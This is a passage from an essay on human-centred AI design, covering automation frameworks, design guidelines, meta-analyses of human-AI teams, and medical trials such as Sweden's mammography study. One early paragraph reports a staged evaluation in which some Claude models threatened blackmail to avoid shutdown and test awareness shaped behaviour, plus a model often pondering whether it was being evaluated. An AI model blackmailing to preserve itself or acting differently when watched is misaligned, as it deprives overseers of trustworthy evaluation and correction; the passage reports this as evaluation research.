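A common reply is that a drug is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's performance can vary between hospitals. Models also change far more often than aspirin does, and each new version needs new evidence. London's supporters can answer that this calls for more testing, repeated in each place, and they would be right about the sepsis model. But it is easier to show by testing that a system fails than to show why. In Michigan, the explanation came from knowing what Epic had trained the model to predict and that its inputs included antibiotic orders. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise needed the hospital software's target, inputs and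 outputs. Neither case required anyone to understand the model's internal workings, and a seller can disclose the information needed with little technical difficulty.

The comparison with drugs is even weaker for advanced language models, because a model may act differently when it is being tested, while a drug does not. Anthropic staged a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovered an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down. The model never resorted to blackmail, although some earlier Claude models had. However, patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Suppressing them might have disturbed its behaviour in other ways, so Anthropic says only that awareness of the test may partly explain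 the good result. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found in one pre-release test that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. For such a system, a clean test record is weaker evidence than it would be for a pill or a sepsis score, and finding out how much weaker requires looking inside the model.

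## What do human-centred designers do differently?

The fourth premise of the human-centred argument is that designers can build AI systems so that people supply what the systems lack. Its advocates have worked out procedures, diagrams and long lists of guidelines for this. Much of the advice is sensible, and designers who followed some of it might have caught the faults in the sepsis alert and the hospital enrolment software. But there is much more advice than evidence that it leads to better systems.

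### The process, from first visit to release

Human-centred designers begin by studying the work, before anyone has chosen a model. They watch people do the job, ask about difficult cases and find out who else the job affects. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) reports the computer scientist James Landay's advice to consider three levels: the user, the community and society. For a self-driving car, the first level includes what the console shows the driver, and the second includes cyclists and pedestrians. The third includes traffic, which could get worse if easy commuting leads people to live further from work. A team that considered this might decide to spend the money on public transport instead. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) summarises Google's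 guidebook for designers, which also starts with the question of whether a problem needs AI at all.

Next, the designers write down what people have to decide, how quickly, and what they know at the time. They do this before they divide the tasks between person and machine and choose what a model should predict.

The fourth step is to build a prototype, which is harder with AI than with ordinary software. A designer can test a booking form by drawing it on paper, but a drawing can't reproduce a model's mistakes. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, add that having a hidden person play the part of the machine, a common technique in interface research, doesn't work well for AI. AI systems change as they learn, and nobody can predict all their errors. The fifth step, testing with users, should therefore include cases in which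 the real model is wrong.

The last step is to monitor the system after release. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, predicted flu outbreaks from people's Google searches. It worked until people began to search differently and Google revised its search algorithms, and the company eventually shut it down. Shneiderman recommends that AI systems keep logs like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can study near misses as well as accidents.

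A technology-centred team may also test and monitor its product, so the two approaches differ mainly in the first three steps. Once a team has a working model, changing what the model predicts or at what point people use its output takes a lot of work.

### Automation and control on separate scales

For decades, engineers who divided tasks between people and machines used a single ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, at level 7 the computer acts first and then tells the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues refined the scale by distinguishing four stages: gathering information, analysing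 it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The car industry's levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, also form a single scale.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale from human control to automation makes designers think every increase in automation must reduce the user's control. His framework puts automation and human control on separate axes, which gives four combinations of high and low.

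| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Phone camera, lift |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman argues that designers should usually aim for both high automation and high human control. Exceptions include the piano, where automation should stay low because people play partly for the pleasure of mastering it, and the airbag, which has to work without human control because it must inflate before a driver could react.

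In his best example, the phone camera, software sets the aperture and focus and corrects for shaking hands. The photographer sees a live preview, chooses the moment, and can touch the screen to refocus if the camera has picked a bush instead of the person behind it. In a lift, passengers press a button, see it light up and watch the floor numbers change, while the machinery handles the doors, the speed and the choice of car.

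Shneiderman also describes a danger zone of excessive automation, in which he places the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS flight-control software, which could push the aircraft's nose down, relied on a single sensor. The designers believed the software could not fail. The manual did not describe it, and the pilots had no training in switching to manual override. Two of the aircraft crashed. The pilots had a means of override but did not know enough to use it, so they had less control than someone would infer from counting the switches in the cockpit.

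A product can have both high automation and high human control if they apply to different decisions. A camera makes many small technical choices, and the photographer makes the few that he or she cares about. For any single decision, more automation still means less human control. No interface can give a driver control over an airbag, for example, because it inflates too fast for anyone to intervene. The ten-level scale describes one decision at a time and Shneiderman's framework describes a whole product, so they conflict less than he suggests.

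Whether a lift gives its passengers high control depends on what counts as control. They choose very little besides a destination, so their control is high only because that is all they want to choose. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation, so for now designers rely on judgement when they place a product on the chart.

It also matters whose control the chart measures. Shneiderman works through four designs for a device that gives morphine to hospital patients:

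- A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control.
- An automated pump chooses doses from the time of day and readings of the patient's body, though these do not measure how much pain the patient feels.
- A hand-held trigger lets the patient request a dose, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses and a limit on the total.
- The preferred design keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and adds a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps.

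In the preferred design the pump still refuses a patient who presses too often. Shneiderman approves of this, because he thinks excessive human control is dangerous too. But a system can rate highly for human control even though the person using it has lost some, because other people's control counts too. With the pump, some of the control belongs to the control centre's staff. The cars Shneiderman hopes for by 2040 would need less from their drivers because regional centres would manage the traffic.

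### Tool or teammate?

Shneiderman later proposed four models for designers to follow, which Xu describes:

- "Supertools" are powerful programs that show users what is happening and let them reverse their actions.
- "Tele-bots" are remotely operated devices, such as surgical robots, that send their operator continuous feedback.
- "Active appliances", such as washing machines, act alone within a narrow task that engineers understand well.
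- "Control centres" let people supervise many automated systems and step in when necessary.

Shneiderman offers them as alternatives to the idea of AI as a teammate, which he has opposed since the 1990s. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wanted software agents that would learn a user's interests and act without being asked. Shneiderman wanted software whose behaviour users could see and predict. His main reason is that people are responsible for what happens when they use a machine, so they need to be able to anticipate what it will do.

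Many human-factors researchers prefer to describe people and AI as teams, and the National Academies committee used that language in the title of its report. Xu takes a middle position. He accepts the critics' concerns as valid, but argues that modern AI is both a tool and a possible collaborator because it can perceive, learn and start actions. He adds that people must keep the leading role and the final authority, which makes his collaborator seem much like a tool that can sometimes start actions unprompted.

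Designers also have to decide whether a machine should act without being asked and whether it should present itself like a person. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers that bear on these questions. People tolerate interruptions poorly unless the matter is urgent. In one experiment, people trusted agents less when the agents had more autonomy over morally significant decisions. In another, people preferred warm agents as teammates, although competence better predicted how well the team performed. Other researchers warn that human-like cues can lead people to trust a machine too much.

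These findings support Shneiderman on how a machine should present itself, because a friendly manner can make people like an agent without making it more useful. They support him less on initiative. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which sharing the lead over time worked best, with the agent introducing goals and people taking over to refine the work. They conclude that users and agents should negotiate control during a task, and that users should always be able to override the agent. An agent that works alone for an hour is also a poor supertool, since nobody steers each step. It fits the control centre better, but the user then becomes a supervisor and faces the difficulties of that role.

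### From principles to requirements

Advice such as "keep people in control" does not tell an engineer what to build. Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023), in *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, try to close this gap with a framework of five parts:

- a hierarchy that leads from general goals to detailed product requirements
- a catalogue of 16 methods, such as human-centred machine learning
- a process that adds human-centred work to every stage of AI development
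- a plan for cooperation between engineers and other specialists
- three widening views of the system, from one person with one machine, through many people and machines together, to society as a whole

The most practical part is the hierarchy, which starts from eight principles, including transparency, human control, safety and accountability. A team turns each principle into guidelines for its own field, and then into requirements it can test. For a hospital alarm, transparency might become the guideline that staff should be able to check the reasons for an alert, and then the requirement that nine out of ten nurses can find the relevant reading within ten seconds. Without a specific requirement like this, a team could call almost any product transparent.

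Xu and colleagues applied the framework to cars that share the driving with a person. They reviewed the literature, consulted industry experts and drew up requirements, but did not build or test a car. The requirements show how hard it is to follow the principles consistently. Drivers should be able to reject or override the car's suggestions, but the car should monitor the driver and take charge if the driver does not respond. That is probably the safer design, but it gives the car final authority in those cases.

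*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) presents a shorter and better-tested list, produced at Microsoft. Its 18 guidelines are grouped by when they apply. At the start, the product should make clear what it can do and how well. During use, it should choose a suitable moment to interrupt. When it is wrong, users should be able to dismiss or correct it easily. Over time, it should change cautiously and tell users about changes. A phone keyboard follows one of the guidelines, "scope services when in doubt", when it offers three or four possible words instead of replacing what the user typed.

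The team developed the list in four phases. They collected 168 recommendations from companies, articles and academic papers, and condensed them to 20 guidelines. Eleven team members then tested these on 13 products, and merged, split or dropped those that caused problems, which left 18. In the third phase, 49 design practitioners looked for examples in 20 popular products, including music recommenders, navigation apps and voice assistants. The practitioners found 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it broke one. The team reworded the guidelines that people had confused, and experts checked the new wording.

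The practitioners often found that products did not explain why they had done something. They had the most difficulty with the guidelines on social norms and bias. One thought a navigation app could not be biased, while another noticed that it assumed every pedestrian walked at a healthy person's speed. Amershi and colleagues suggest that companies may need a more varied group of evaluators to spot such biases.

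This validation shows that the guidelines are clear and apply to many products, but not that products that follow them work better. Still, Microsoft did more than Google and Apple. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) found that neither company had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines.

Zhu and colleagues wrote their principles because the 2019 guidelines suit limited tasks such as search better than agents that remember past sessions and act for the user. They add advice against encouraging unhealthy dependence, for example through flattery. They also tell designers to put consistency ahead of accuracy, because users can adapt to errors only if they are predictable. That is reasonable where users soon learn of errors, but a doctor who finds out months later, or never, that a diagnosis was wrong has little chance to adapt.

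Zhu and colleagues argue that poor interaction, and not only limited capability, is holding agents back. They cite a finding that human maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written software changes that pass a standard benchmark. But the maintainers may simply be rejecting bad code, which a more capable model could fix without any change to the interaction.

### White-box agents

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (October 2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan propose "white-box agents" that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, along with the drafts and other materials they produce on the way. A person who can see an intermediate step can change it, and so take part in the work instead of only accepting or rejecting the result. Most developers, by contrast, judge an agent by its final output, and its intermediate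 steps may be hidden or too unlike human work to follow.

Unger and Narayanan's best argument is a thought experiment about programming. Coding agents write source code, which programmers can read and edit. They imagine that open-source software had never existed and that developers had trained agents to produce finished programs directly in binary, which only machines read. They think such agents would have replaced programmers instead of extending their abilities, and that many other professions are heading for something similar.

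They trace the problem largely to data. Public code repositories record how programmers build software step by step, but lawyers and doctors leave no comparable public record. A model trained only on finished paintings cannot guide someone through making one. Companies are now collecting records of how people work, and Meta has studied its own employees to do so. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that the companies mostly want to automate the work, and the same records could be used either for that or to help people do the work themselves.

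The proposal is a research agenda and describes its suggestions as tentative. It also has to deal with the fact that a model's written account of its reasoning can be false. Source code largely avoids this problem because the computer runs the same code that the programmer reads. A list of assumptions beside a medical recommendation has no such connection with the result, since the model may have written the list afterwards. Designers could create that connection by making each later step depend on the visible earlier ones. If a doctor corrects an assumption and the recommendation does not change when it should, the list played no part in producing the recommendation.

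White-box agents would also need to respond quickly. Unger and Narayanan compare today's slow agents to a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question. People can delegate work to such a colleague but can't really have a conversation with them.

### Redesigning an alarm for deteriorating patients

An invented example shows how these methods might affect the three failings. A hospital tool scores every patient each hour for the risk of sudden deterioration. Its developers trained it to predict transfers to intensive care. When a score is high, the ward nurse gets an alert and has to acknowledge it.

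The designers spend several shifts on the wards, including nights. They learn that the nurse usually has to choose between repeating the patient's readings, calling the ward doctor and calling the emergency team. Nurses take readings less often at night, so some scores are based on readings that are six hours old. Nurses take readings more often when they are worried about a patient, and the model has learned to treat frequent readings as a sign of danger. Transfers to intensive care also depend on whether a bed is free and on how soon staff notice that a patient is getting worse. They may notice later if the patient does not speak their language.

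| Change | Failing it addresses |
|---|---|
| Predict organ failure, cardiac arrest and unexpected death instead of transfers | Bias |
| Count missed cases separately by age, sex, ethnicity and language | Bias |
| Remove the frequency of readings from the model's inputs | Fragility |
| Withhold the score when readings are too old, and tell the nurse why | Fragility |
| Run the tool unseen on each ward before release to set the threshold, then keep checking it | Fragility |
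| Show which readings changed and when, so that the nurse can take them again | Interpretability |
| Link each alert to the nurse's three choices, and drop the duty to acknowledge it | None of the three |

Several of these changes have drawbacks. Removing the frequency of readings would probably make the tool less accurate on paper, because a nurse's worry is a real sign of illness. But nurses already know when they are worried, and the old score would have been less reliable on a ward with different monitoring habits. The new target may also be biased. Doctors detect organ failure partly through blood tests, and they may order fewer tests for patients whose illness they have overlooked. The separate counts would not reveal this if they relied on the same records, so the team might need to examine a sample of patients directly.

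When the system shows which readings changed, the nurse can check them at the bedside in a minute or two. This is more useful on a ward than a list of statistical weights, although it does not explain how the model combined the readings. Some of these changes are consistent with Microsoft's guidelines. For example, withholding a doubtful score is one way to "scope services when in doubt".

As with the sepsis model, data scientists could make most of these changes once they knew what was wrong. Watching the night shift helps mainly by revealing the faults. It also leads to the last change, which doesn't correct a fault in the model but is probably the one nurses would notice most.

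### Do these methods produce better systems?

To test the methods properly, researchers could have one team redesign the alarm in this way and another improve it by technical means alone, then randomly assign the two versions to wards and count harmed patients and false alerts. Even that trial would not show which of the seven changes had helped. It would also need many wards, or many pairs of teams, to separate the effect of the method from the talent of the people using it.

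There is little evidence from comparisons of this kind. Li and colleagues note that researchers have often tested older design principles by redesigning a product and comparing the two versions, but that many compared a working system with a mock-up. Redesigning a working AI system costs much more. SepsisLab, the alternative to Epic's alert, has had only a small test with archived data. Zhu and colleagues assessed nine existing agents against their own principles. Such an assessment can identify possible faults but cannot show whether correcting them would help.

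Li and colleagues, three of whom worked at Microsoft, made the most systematic comparison, but with descriptions of imaginary products. For each of the 18 guidelines, they surveyed people about two short descriptions of an office program, one in which it followed the guideline and one in which it did not. In one pair, a presentation-coaching feature either listed what it would comment on, such as speed and filler words, or told users only that it would improve their style. Two of the 18 surveys failed because participants did not see the intended difference. In the other 16, 87 per cent of 1,043 people preferred the product that followed the guideline.

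The preference varied widely. Only 61 per cent chose a program that tailored its definitions of acronyms to the user's workplace, because others wanted to see every definition or worried about privacy. By contrast, 64 out of 65 people preferred a product that explained its actions. This is a reason to be cautious about the whole method, because explanations often misled people in the experiments with real tasks. Li and colleagues say they set out to study preferences and perceptions, not to prove that the guidelines work.

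### Who takes part, and when

Participatory design goes further than user testing by giving users a share in design decisions. It began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where researchers worked with trade unions on the introduction of computers. At the Stanford conference, Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University described similar work with an American hospitality union. A casino had replaced its bartenders with automated systems. The cocktail servers, who still had to carry the drinks, complained that the machines were slow and the drinks poor. They had to send in smaller orders, and they earned less in tips. A designer who consulted only the casino's managers could easily have missed these problems, because the machines were meant to do the bartenders' jobs, not the servers'.

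Consultation can also fail to give people any real influence. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, described citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs. She classed consultation as "tokenism" when officials ask for opinions but keep every decision. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, warns of similar "participation-washing" in AI, in which a project uses people's time and knowledge without giving them lasting influence. Landay's answer is to make outside experts partners from the start. Early involvement helps, but a nurse who attends every meeting still has little influence if the hospital has already signed the contract.

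Real participation brings out conflicts that discussion may not resolve, since managers and servers want different things from an automated bar.

Some teams skip these steps. Xu and colleagues collect findings from earlier studies of AI development, in which specialists in human-centred design often joined after others had set the requirements. Some teams asked business clients, rather than the people who would use the system, what was needed, and tests often overlooked bias. The findings don't show how often teams skip steps.

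Ahmad and colleagues surveyed 29 professionals about how they set requirements for AI. Most agreed that teams should consider every human-centred topic on the researchers' list, from users' needs to the handling of errors. Most recorded requirements with Microsoft Office or UML, a standard set of software diagrams, which the researchers consider poorly suited to AI. The survey was small and mostly covered what people thought teams should do. People who agree that users' needs matter may not have the weeks it takes to interview users such as night nurses. A hospital offered a "human-centred" product would learn more by asking the seller whom it consulted, when, and what it changed as a result.

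## Do people and AI do better together than apart?

The third premise of the human-centred argument is that people can supply what AI systems lack. Researchers often test this by comparing people who use an AI with people who work alone, but people can improve their scores on that test without contributing anything, by copying every answer from a more accurate AI. A harder test compares the person and AI together with whichever of the two does better alone. Pairs that pass this test show complementarity, which some researchers call synergy.

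### What 420 papers show on average

The largest body of evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents do most of the work, searching for papers, deciding which ones qualify, extracting the numbers, and repeating the process as new experiments appear. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences between two conditions) from 420 papers.

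People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect of g = 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But they did worse than the better of the two parties, with g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The measure, Hedges' g, expresses a difference in units of the usual spread between scores:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂)/s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two average scores, s is their pooled standard deviation, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. On a test where s is 10 points, a g of 0.53 means a gain of about 5 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average person above roughly 70 per cent of those working alone. A g of −0.35 on the same test would mean the pair scored 3.5 points below the better of the two working alone.

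Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis, from 2024, covered 370 effect sizes and mostly older, non-generative AI. It found the same pattern: human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. The two analyses share few experiments, so the newer result is a real replication. The newer result does not show that pairs have become worse, because −0.23 lies within its confidence interval.

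The harder comparison has much less evidence behind it, because only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a test of the AI alone. Without eight outliers among those experiments, the loss shrank to 0.20, which is still unlikely to be chance. The method may also exaggerate the loss a little. When a person and an AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in a given experiment does so by luck, and the pair is then compared with that lucky score.

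Results also varied widely, and chance accounts for only 6 or 7 per cent of that variation, so the averages are a poor forecast for any particular hospital or office. The averages also combine measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains for people working with AI over people working alone.

Of the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined, relative skill was the strongest predictor of the gain over people alone. The gain was large when the AI was better at the task than the person, but not when the person was better. Experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task had better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the team reports no matching improvement over the better of the two. This fits Bansal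 and colleagues' finding that explanations make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

These links are exploratory. The team tested each factor separately and did not correct for the number of tests, and experiments with a division of labour may have differed from the rest in other ways. The result for relative skill is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 data. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs in those older experiments beat the better party by 0.46 when the person was better and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. The 0.46 gain was the best evidence that a weaker AI can help a stronger person, but the 2026 analysis did not find so wide a margin.

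Automated extraction can introduce errors. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an agent built on another company's model checked further samples of 30. The agent agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, where the disagreements arose when it could not obtain the text. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring about the numbers, but the samples were small, and models from different companies can make the same mistake.

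### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose an AI answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 72 (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong on 2 (0.1 × 0.2). They will disagree on the other 26, and the AI will be right on 18 of those.

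When the two agree, the person has no reason to change the answer, so the pair's score depends on the disagreements. A person who always sides with the AI gets 90, the same as the AI alone. To beat that score, the person must pick the right side in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69 per cent. Tossing a coin each time would give 72 + 13 = 85, which is lower than the AI's score alone.

Assuming that the person and the AI make errors independently is optimistic, because a blurred scan or an ambiguous question tends to mislead both. If both are wrong on 8 questions instead of 2, and their overall accuracy stays the same, the task becomes much harder.

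| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Disagreements | 26 | 14 |
| Share the person must settle correctly to beat the AI | More than 69% | More than 86% |
| Highest possible score for the pair | 98 | 92 |

Someone who settles 80 per cent of disagreements correctly would help if the person's and the AI's errors were independent, bringing the pair's accuracy to about 93 per cent. If their errors overlapped, the same skill would do harm, leaving the pair at only 89 per cent.

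To beat the AI, the person has to overrule it correctly more often than wrongly. With overlapping errors, a person who overruled the AI at every disagreement would be wrong six times out of seven. Beating the AI also gets harder as it improves. If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the same person would have to settle more than 96 per cent of disagreements correctly.

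Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, offer a general theory of these limits. They measure the overlap by ρ, the correlation between the two parties' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent. If the person is wrong at rate h and the AI at rate m, then:

P(both wrong) = hm + ρ√(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))

P(disagree) = h + m − 2 × P(both wrong)

With h = 0.2 and m = 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 gives the table's second column, where the person and the AI are both wrong on 8 per cent of questions and disagree on 14 per cent. At a correlation of about 0.67, the person is wrong every time the AI is, so the person cannot improve on the AI's answers.

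In practice nobody knows which side of a disagreement is right, but each answer may come with a level of confidence. According to the theory, above a certain threshold of correlation, no rule based on the two answers and their confidence levels can beat the better party. Below that threshold, the possible gain depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the researchers' test of 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 per cent on average, while pairs above it had no measurable gain.

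The theory is less useful for predicting where the threshold lies. Guo and colleagues give a formula for it, but the formula holds only when the two parties are equally accurate and do little better than chance, so it does not apply to the example of 90 and 80 per cent. They say that near-perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, which conflicts with the formula, where the threshold rises with accuracy. The theory also does not cover conversation, in which a person and an AI might reach an answer that neither would have given alone.

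Before pairing a person with an AI, it helps to measure how far their errors overlap and whether either can tell when they are likely to be wrong. Princeton's reliability tests suggest that current agents are bad at recognising when they are likely to be wrong.

In the image tests, a formula combined the person's answer with the AI's, taking into account the confidence of each. For pairs below the threshold, the combined answers were 82.3 per cent accurate, compared with 78.4 per cent for always following the AI. The people in these pairs contributed something the models lacked, but the formula made the final decision.

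### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Designers can avoid some of these disagreements by giving the person and the AI different jobs. The best test of this in medicine is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

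In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the trial's three main reports. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, a rise of about 29 per cent. It also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, checked whether higher detection with AI came with more missed cancers. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

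The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the fall may be due to chance. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's announcement is therefore true of the counts but could mislead. Gommers and colleagues showed, as they had set out to, that AI-supported screening was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure. The trial did not measure whether the method saves lives or leads to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm.

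MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it. The trial had no AI-only group, so it cannot show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. This result is consistent with the meta-analysis, in which a division of labour was associated with better results. In MASAI, radiologists still read every mammogram, but the software directed the second reader to the examinations with the highest risk.

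A better model might not make this arrangement much more effective. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers. The researchers suggest that the accuracy of AI alone may be levelling off, and that the remaining challenge may be how best to combine it with radiologists. England has launched a larger trial, set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

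### Doctors with a language model, and the model alone

The results are less encouraging when a doctor and an AI both attempt the whole task. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have written poor prompts, settled on a diagnosis too early or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test any of these explanations.

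*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which access to GPT-4 helped more. In it, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Access to the model raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since extended) tested a newer model on 100 cases adapted from questions that doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford. In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six patients. They had ordinary reference sources for two patients, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for two. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a particular test. A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and left out the harmful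 ones, with the greatest weight on actions that could prevent or cause severe harm.

AI help improved the physicians' plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. In cases where the physicians used the chat window, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages, and they often left good suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated how the physicians would have scored if they had added every recommendation from the chat to their plans. The combined plans would have beaten both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it, so the physicians' plans and the model's recommendations each included useful things that the other lacked.

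That calculation does not show that the combination would beat the best AI alone. The physicians' short exchanges may not have drawn out everything GPT-5.4 could offer, and a model with a carefully written prompt performs better. The scoring also rewards completeness. It often counted an action as missing when a plan only implied it, and doctors may leave out routine follow-up advice. Some of the gap between doctors and models may therefore come from what they wrote down rather than from a difference in knowledge.

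Other medical studies also give mixed results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of clinicians working with language models. In the studies that tested clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together, the combination did not always beat the AI alone.

Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking AI's advice could explain why it helps more with mammograms than with diagnosis. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. The idea is plausible and fits the maze experiments, but the medical trials did not test it. The form of the advice also seems to matter. It had a large effect on physicians' accuracy in a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*,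 where neither the model's standard output nor its list of possible diagnoses gave a clear gain over no advice.

### Poor design, or no need for the person?

A person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone because the designers have combined them badly or because the person has nothing to add. These problems call for opposite remedies. In the example with independent errors, the person is right and the AI wrong on 8 questions out of 100, and a better design might put that knowledge to use. With overlapping errors there are only 2 such questions, so even a perfect arrangement would gain just two points over the AI alone, and the person's time might be better spent elsewhere.

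Researchers can tell these situations apart by recording the person's and the AI's answers before either sees the other's, then counting how often only the person is right. They also need to check whether anyone could have recognised those cases at the time, because a team can't achieve a score that depends on hindsight.

Some failures seem to come from how people combine AI predictions with their own judgement. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and treated them as independent of their own judgement when they were not. Software that combined the two assessments might have avoided both mistakes.

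Dividing the cases between the person and the AI can also work better than asking the person to review everything. Say 80 of 100 cases are routine and 20 are unusual. The AI gets 78 of the routine cases right but only 12 of the unusual ones, for an overall accuracy of 90 per cent. The person is right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds. If the AI handles the routine cases and the person handles the unusual ones, together they will get 78 + 16 = 94 right, and nobody has to settle a disagreement. This division depends on knowing which cases are unusual before anyone knows the answers. If the AI cannot recognise them, it will keep some cases it should have passed to the person.

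The third premise is sound if it means only that people sometimes have knowledge that an AI system lacks. The image tests and the physicians' plans both support that. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that a person working with an AI will usually add this knowledge to the result. Advocates of human supervision need the stronger claim, at least when they defend supervision on grounds of accuracy.

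The missing knowledge can come from another AI model instead of a person. Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's medical plans. Review by a different model improved the plans more than self-review did, apparently because models from different companies make partly different errors. Review by a different model did not always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. But it gives opponents of human supervision an alternative to relying on a single model.

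Advocates can fairly reply that these comparisons favour the AI. In a written case, somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to record, so even the "AI alone" has had human help. Most of the experiments are also too short to show whether people lose skill by relying on AI or learn to work with it better. And using the AI alone may not be an option. If a hospital requires a doctor to make the final decision, the useful comparison for its patients is between that doctor with and without the AI.

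## Can people oversee a system that is usually right?

Hospitals, airlines and lawmakers often rely on a person to step in when an automated system fails. If the system rarely fails, that person gets little practice and may have stopped paying attention. Human-factors researchers have studied this problem for more than forty years. Advocates of human-centred design cite their findings as a reason to design AI better, but the findings also cast doubt on the human supervision that these advocates usually want to keep.

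### What automation leaves for the person

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge argued that automating industrial plants could make the operator's job harder. In Bainbridge's account, engineers considered the operator unreliable and gave as much of the work as possible to machines. The operator kept the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate, and also had to watch the machines and take over when something went wrong.

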